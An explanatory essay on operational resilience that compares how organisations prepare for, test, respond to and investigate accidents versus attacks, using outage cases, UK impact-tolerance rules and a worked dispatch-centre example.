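American aviation treats honest mistakes and crimes differently. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, controllers and others. A person who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, but the protection does not cover crimes. This arrangement supports having separate rules for the people involved, but not caring less about accidents, since its purpose is to prevent them.

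### Secrecy and open learning

Preventing accidents depends on publishing what went wrong, because operators can then avoid failures that have already happened to others. Security teams have good reasons to keep details private while attackers might use them. If security teams took charge of every outage, some lessons would probably stay inside the company.

Prince's open report describes the database query that returned too many entries and the 200-item limit that the resulting file exceeded. The system normally used about 60 items. Other engineers can use these details to check for similar assumptions in their own software.

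Security is only one reason organisations keep failures secret. Rogers said that organisations were releasing little about the November outages because they did not know the cause, were still investigating or feared lawsuits from shareholders. A company whose failure was purely accidental has just as much reason to fear such lawsuits. Security researchers regularly publish flaws once the supplier has had time to repair them, and operators could publish accident reports in the same way.

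That compromise works less well for equipment that takes years to replace. Cloudflare restored its service before it explained the fault, so readers could do little harm with the details. The FAA has published the number of connection attempts that destabilised its old routers, and it cannot replace them all quickly. Publishing that number helps other network operators, but it may also help someone who wants to ground American flights again.

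### Separate methods

Security and reliability engineers have developed different habits of thought. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues in *Schneider on Security* that designers should decide on the threats, meaning capable adversaries with a motive, before they choose any defences, because otherwise they may defend against the wrong threat. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook, Ross Anderson compares the skill security engineers need to a chess player's, which comes from studying many past attacks from opening to outcome.

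Imagining an attacker adds little when a queue grows because customers retry, or when a sepsis model is used on a new kind of patient. Engineers have queueing formulas for the first problem and statistical tests for the second. Measurements on image classifiers also support keeping the methods for accidents and attacks separate. Taori and colleagues found practically no correlation between a model's robustness to attacks and its robustness to newly collected photographs.

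The overlap is larger in computer systems as a whole. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google engineers, argues that many technologies and practices serve both security and reliability, and that organisations should consider both from the start of a design. Backups help after a ransomware attack or a mistaken deletion. Isolating parts of a network from each other can contain an intruder or a flood of faulty messages.

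Programmers check the length and format of user input before using it, because an attacker may have written it. Cloudflare had trusted the file that brought down its network because its own systems had produced it. After the outage, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, promised that the company would check such files as strictly as it checks user input.

Google's *Introductory Material*, the first part of the same book, warns that the aims can also conflict. An electronic door that unlocks when the power fails lets people escape from a fire but also lets a thief in. Google met a similar problem in September 2012, when protection against theft made an ordinary overload much harder to end. An announcement to staff sent so many people to an internal password store that the store failed. To restart it, engineers needed a smart card from a safe. Engineers in Australia could not open their safe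 because its combination was in the password store, and they eventually drilled into it.

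## What equal treatment would require of an organisation

An organisation can say it takes accidents as seriously as attacks without changing anything it does. To check the claim, an outsider could ask how long each critical function is allowed to stop, which ordinary events could stop it, and whether anyone has tested the fallback. UK financial regulators already ask banks and insurers similar questions.

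### A limit that ignores the cause

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) requires banks and insurers to name their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. An impact tolerance is the longest or most severe disruption of a critical function that an organisation has decided it can accept. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* also requires firms to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet this requirement.

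To set a tolerance, a bank can ask whether a day without payments would endanger it or the country's financial stability. If not, it considers a longer stoppage, and it sets the limit before the point where the danger begins. The PRA tells firms to assume that a disruption will happen and to ignore its cause and probability. The limit also applies at peak times, so a bank that can tolerate four hours without payments must plan to restore them within four hours on its busiest day, whether a faulty update or an intruder stopped them.

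A service that keeps running on unreliable data is outside its tolerance too. This seems to cover some silent machine-learning failures, which most reporting rules miss. According to JD Supra's *New operational resilience requirements and guidance for UK financial services firms*, firms must also tell the regulators when they exceed a tolerance, so the duty to report depends on the disruption, not on whether there was an attacker.

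The rules have a gap because a tolerance applies to a single disruption, not to how often disruptions happen. A bank with a four-hour limit could be unable to process payments for three hours every week without exceeding it. The PRA also bases the limit on danger to the firm, its policyholders or the financial system, and customers may suffer sooner. In its example, a disruption at a firm that looks after investors' securities harms customers after six hours but endangers the firm only after eight. A second regulator covers harm to consumers, so the firm can work to the shorter limit. A hospital that borrowed the idea should start from harm to patients.

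A tolerance also does not settle how much to spend on prevention. Managers still need probabilities for that, and for attacks they need to consider how an opponent would respond. But a tolerance does give someone a duty to act. The board must approve the tolerances, and the PRA expects one named senior manager, or at most three jointly, to hold overall responsibility for resilience.

### A threat model for accidents

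A hazard list is the equivalent, for accidents, of a security team's threat model. It records the distribution shifts, surges in load and system changes that could stop a function. Each entry needs a trigger, a first sign, a fallback and an owner.

Take an invented dispatch centre that receives 120 calls an hour from people who need urgent help. An AI tool resolves 40% of the calls, which leaves 72 for people. Managers have cut the staff to nine dispatchers, who can each take ten calls an hour, or 90 in total. Part of the centre's hazard list might look like this:

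| Hazard | Trigger | First sign | Fallback | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | A heatwave brings symptoms the tool has rarely met | Dispatchers reopen more of the calls it closed | The tool abstains and passes these calls to a dispatcher | Medical director |
| Surge | A storm doubles the number of calls | A weather warning, then a growing queue | A recorded message and off-duty staff | Shift supervisor |
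| Change | The supplier updates the tool's model | The tool resolves far more or far fewer than 40% of calls | The previous version, with dispatchers covering meanwhile | IT manager |

An owner can check each entry. If the centre would exceed its tolerance 24 minutes after a storm begins, an alarm that takes 30 minutes to go off is too slow. If the fallback is the previous version of the model, somebody should have restored it at least once.

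An organisation can't list every hazard, but it can start with past incidents and near misses, and the PRA suggests including those from other industries. A list can obscure the importance of combinations. Ten hazards make 45 pairs, and the pairs to examine first are those that need the same fallback. For example, the same nine dispatchers would have to handle both a storm and a failure of the AI tool. Similarly, the San Francisco blackout stalled Waymo's cars and also occupied the firefighters who had to move them.

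### Is the fallback big enough?

Suppose a storm brings 240 calls an hour to the centre and the AI tool fails. The dispatchers can answer 90, so 150 calls an hour go unanswered.

An organisation that assessed each hazard alone would not have predicted this shortfall. If the tool kept working through the storm, 144 calls would reach the dispatchers, 54 more than they can take. If the tool failed on an ordinary day, calls would exceed their capacity by 30. Those shortfalls add up to only 84. The shortfall when both happen together is much larger because the separate calculations each count the same 18 calls of spare capacity, and because the tool would have resolved twice as many calls in the storm as on an ordinary day.

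Suppose also that the centre's impact tolerance is 60 callers waiting at once. The table compares three remedies, ignoring people who hang up or redial.

| Preparation | Calls for dispatchers per hour | Dispatchers' capacity per hour | Unanswered per hour | Time until 60 are waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 90 | 150 | 24 minutes |
| Three more dispatchers on every shift | 240 | 120 | 120 | 30 minutes |
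| A forecast, so that six off-duty dispatchers come in beforehand | 240 | 150 | 90 | 40 minutes |
| A recorded message that answers a quarter of callers | 180 | 90 | 90 | 40 minutes |
| All three | 180 | 180 | 0 on average | Depends on how calls bunch |

Even with all three, the centre has no spare capacity, so callers would still queue whenever calls arrived close together. It would need a few more people to stay reliably within its tolerance.

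The recorded message does as much as six extra dispatchers and costs almost nothing, if it runs on equipment that does not depend on the AI tool. The forecast matters because the six off-duty dispatchers need to be called in early. If they arrived an hour after the storm began, 150 callers would already be waiting.

An attacker could cause the same shortfall as the storm, 150 calls an hour, by disabling the tool and adding 120 fake calls an hour to the usual 120. If dispatchers cannot tell fake calls from real ones, half of the 90 calls they answer are fake, and only 45 of the 120 real callers get through.

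The same preparations also work less well against an attack. The centre has no forecast of it, fake callers ignore a recorded message, and the attacker can make more calls if the centre adds dispatchers. The centre also needs other defences, such as having its telephone company block suspicious calls. If the company blocked 90% of the fake calls, 132 calls an hour would remain and the shortfall would fall to 42. The centre would also have to find out how the attacker disabled the tool and close that route before switching the tool back on.

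### Breaking things on purpose

A calculation like this assumes that the recorded message plays and that the off-duty staff answer their phones. Fault-injection testing, which software companies call chaos engineering, checks such assumptions by deliberately causing a failure. The video service Netflix popularised it with a program that switches off randomly chosen servers. In *Chaos Engineering* (2017), Netflix engineers describe the conditions a system should withstand, including broken hardware, a surge of requests and a malformed setting, all of which can occur without an attacker.

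Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, explain how such an experiment works. One Netflix service remembers where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, though they lose their place. Engineers test this in four steps:

1. They pick 1% of users at random for the experiment and another 1% for comparison.
2. They send each group to its own small set of servers, and make every request to the bookmark service fail for the experimental group.
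3. They count how many people in each group manage to start a video.
4. If the experimental group does clearly worse, watching a video depends on the bookmark service in a way nobody intended.

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real intruder would. It finds stolen passwords that still work, routes from one network into another and alarms that nobody watches. In 2023 a red team from the US agency CISA broke into another federal agency and went unnoticed for about five months. Neither red teaming nor fault-injection testing replaces the other, because a red team has little reason to test the effects of a storm, and a fault-injection test will not reveal that an intruder has been reading email.

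#### Does either kind of test reduce outages?

Fault injection should help because it runs error-handling code that seldom runs in normal use. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2015) examined 198 user-reported failures in large distributed systems. In 92% of the catastrophic ones, the software had mishandled an error that was not fatal in itself. Sometimes the error-handling code was empty or contained only a programmer's note to finish it later.

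Companies find weaknesses this way. *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (Marcano, Mikowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 180,000 automated tests at Uber, in which a language model operated the company's apps while other software made background services fail. The tests found 23 weaknesses, twelve of them severe enough to stop people requesting a trip or ordering food. About 70% of the 23 involved a supposedly optional service that turned out to be necessary. *Can My Microservice Tolerate an Unreliable Database?* (2024) describes tests at an American food delivery company that reproduced database failures behind past outages, and concludes that earlier testing could have avoided several of those outages. That conclusion is easier to reach afterwards, when engineers know which failures to reproduce.

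Neither study measured whether outages became rarer. Marcano and colleagues say their 23 weaknesses would have become live incidents, but some might have stayed dormant for years. The wider literature offers little further evidence. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 practitioners' articles on the method, 32 of them from vendors' websites. In *Chaos Engineering* (2024), a review of 96 sources, the most common kind of academic paper proposed a new technique, which usually means nobody had fully tested it in practice.

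Large outages are also too rare for a quick comparison. If one company averages four a year and a similar company that uses fault injection averages three, the gap between their totals would take about 28 years to reach twice the standard deviation due to chance. A convincing study would need dozens of companies. Evaluating red teams is even harder, because a year without a successful attack may mean that the defences improved or that the attackers went elsewhere.

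### When the test causes the outage

Workday caused an outage in November 2026 by testing its own recovery plan. Its software handles payroll and working hours for more than 11,500 organisations. IBTimes Australia's *Workday Down?* reports that disaster recovery services unexpectedly connected to the live databases and left some data "in an inconsistent state". Workday took parts of its service offline to investigate. Users began reporting trouble at about 3:45 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, when many workers were about to record their week's hours, and some could not clock out. Hollywood Life's *Workday Outage*, citing People magazine, says the fault affected two data centres and that service returned at about 11 a.m. on Saturday, some 19 hours later.

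The test revealed a weakness, since a recovery system that can accidentally alter live data is dangerous at any time, but it also harmed customers. The obvious precaution is a barrier that does not depend on correct settings, such as giving the recovery site no password for the live databases. The PRA tells firms that testing should not pose a material risk of disruption, and that they should assess that risk before testing live systems.

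Netflix accepts that every experiment could cause an incident, and limits the damage in advance. Basiri and colleagues describe experiments that run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are at work, and that stop automatically if too many customers have trouble. Together, the experiments may affect no more than 5% of a region's traffic. Uber is stricter, because a failed test could leave a passenger stranded. Marcano and colleagues injected faults only into requests from test accounts.

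These limits also mean that an experiment on 1% of users, like the early stage of a rollout, can miss a defect that depends on heavy load, such as the one in Microsoft's gateways. Finding such defects takes a larger exercise. Netflix also simulates the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region, according to *Chaos Engineering*.

Whether a large exercise is worth the risk depends on what it might prevent. Netflix engineers quoted by the IEEE Computer Society say the harm from a test should be orders of magnitude smaller than the outage it prevents. Suppose an exercise has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million outage, for an expected cost of $10,000. It pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $10 million outage by more than 0.1 percentage points. Few companies can estimate that reduction, so it is more practical to make the exercise safer.

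### Acting before anyone knows the cause

The FAA needed nearly three weeks to produce a preliminary explanation of its ground stop, FedScoop reports. An organisation can't wait that long to respond, so its response plan has to work whether the cause is an accident or an attack.

Restoring the function comes first, and people can often do that without repairing the failed system. The dispatch centre can play its recorded message and call in staff whatever caused the AI tool to stop working. According to Hindustan Times, when part of the US National Security Agency's internal communications failed on 17 November, officials staggered staff arrivals at Fort Meade so that people would not all log in at once. During the Workday outage, employers could record hours by hand.

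Sometimes a service should stay off. The PRA accepts that running a service can do more harm than suspending it if a firm cannot vouch for its data, and says that a tolerance should not force a firm to act inappropriately. Workday chose suspension when it locked customers out.

Engineers also have to save evidence while they make repairs, and the two aims conflict. Restarting a server erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder or a software fault. If 200 servers have failed in the same way, engineers can disconnect two, copy their memory and disks, and restart the other 198, which leaves 1% of capacity offline. They should also copy the logs to a place where the affected accounts cannot delete them, write down each repair with its time, and pause unrelated changes. Until they can rule out an intruder, they should keep the backups disconnected from any machine they do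 not trust.

An organisation should state publicly only what it has established. The dispatch centre might say: "Our automated call service stopped at 2.10 p.m. Dispatchers are taking calls and waits are long. We do not know the cause. We are checking for an intrusion and have found no sign of one so far. We will report again at 3 p.m." Announcing that there was no attack would claim more than the centre knew. Sandra Leiterman, who directs cybersecurity education at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, handled the uncertainty well in November. In remarks carried by Hindustan Times, she called an attack "one potential explanation", alongside software faults, bad configurations, ageing equipment and shared infrastructure. Workday promised customers an update every 30 minutes and gave no restoration time while it was still looking for a safe way to restore service.

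### Independent investigation

After service returns, someone has to investigate, and the organisation that failed has reasons to prefer some answers. Microsoft investigated its own outage and gave customers' administrators a preliminary report on 16 November and a full one later, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026). Both reports were useful, and Microsoft admitted that its containment had failed, but it also decided which questions to ask. After the ground stop, the FAA, its contractor and two equipment makers each described the same events with a different emphasis. The Transportation Department's inspector general may settle the dispute, though the head of that department has already publicly blamed the contractor.

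A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates American aviation accidents. It neither runs nor regulates air traffic, and it publishes its findings. Federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, which addresses one of the fears that keep companies silent. The board also follows up on its recommendations. After a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it made 50 recommendations. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the board publicly rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 responses.

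The board cannot force the FAA to adopt its recommendations, though it can embarrass the agency. One recommendation would require more aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots nearby traffic. In simulations, this equipment could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before it, according to AVweb's *NTSB*. The FAA has not said whether it will pursue such a rule.

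No established body investigates cloud and AI failures generally, although some bodies have done part of this work. The NTSB investigates some failures of AI in vehicles. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, it found that the software had not been designed to allow for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to review computer security incidents, and in 2024 the board published a highly critical report on how intruders had broken into Microsoft's email service. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in January 2025.

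An investigator that treated accidents and attacks equally would choose its cases by which function was lost. For example, it could investigate any outage that stops emergency calls for more than an hour. It would need a legal right to the logs, and it might have to withhold some details while attackers could still use them.

### Which measures serve which cause

An organisation can use one plan for much of this work, but some measures deal mainly with accidents and others mainly with attacks.

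| Measure | Use against accidents | Use against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Impact tolerances | Limit the disruption | Limit the disruption |
| A rehearsed manual fallback | Keeps the function going | Keeps the function going |
| Backups on a separate system | Undo a mistaken deletion | Undo ransomware damage, if the intruder cannot reach them |
| Load shedding and retry limits | Let an overloaded service recover | Help during a flood, but may turn away real users |
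| Staged release | Exposes faulty updates early | Limits a tampered update, but delays security patches |
| Protected logs and independent investigation | Show what to repair | Show what to repair and may identify the attacker |
| Hazard list and forecasts | Prepare for shifts, surges and changes | Little, unless an attacker causes the same conditions |
| Abstention on unfamiliar inputs | Sends unusual cases to a person | Little, if the attacker designs inputs to look ordinary |
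| Fault-injection testing | Finds mishandled errors and hidden dependencies | Checks recovery, but not how an intruder gets in |
| Red teaming | Little | Finds ways in and alarms that fail |
| Call blocking and new passwords after an intrusion | Almost none | Stop a flood and shut out an intruder |
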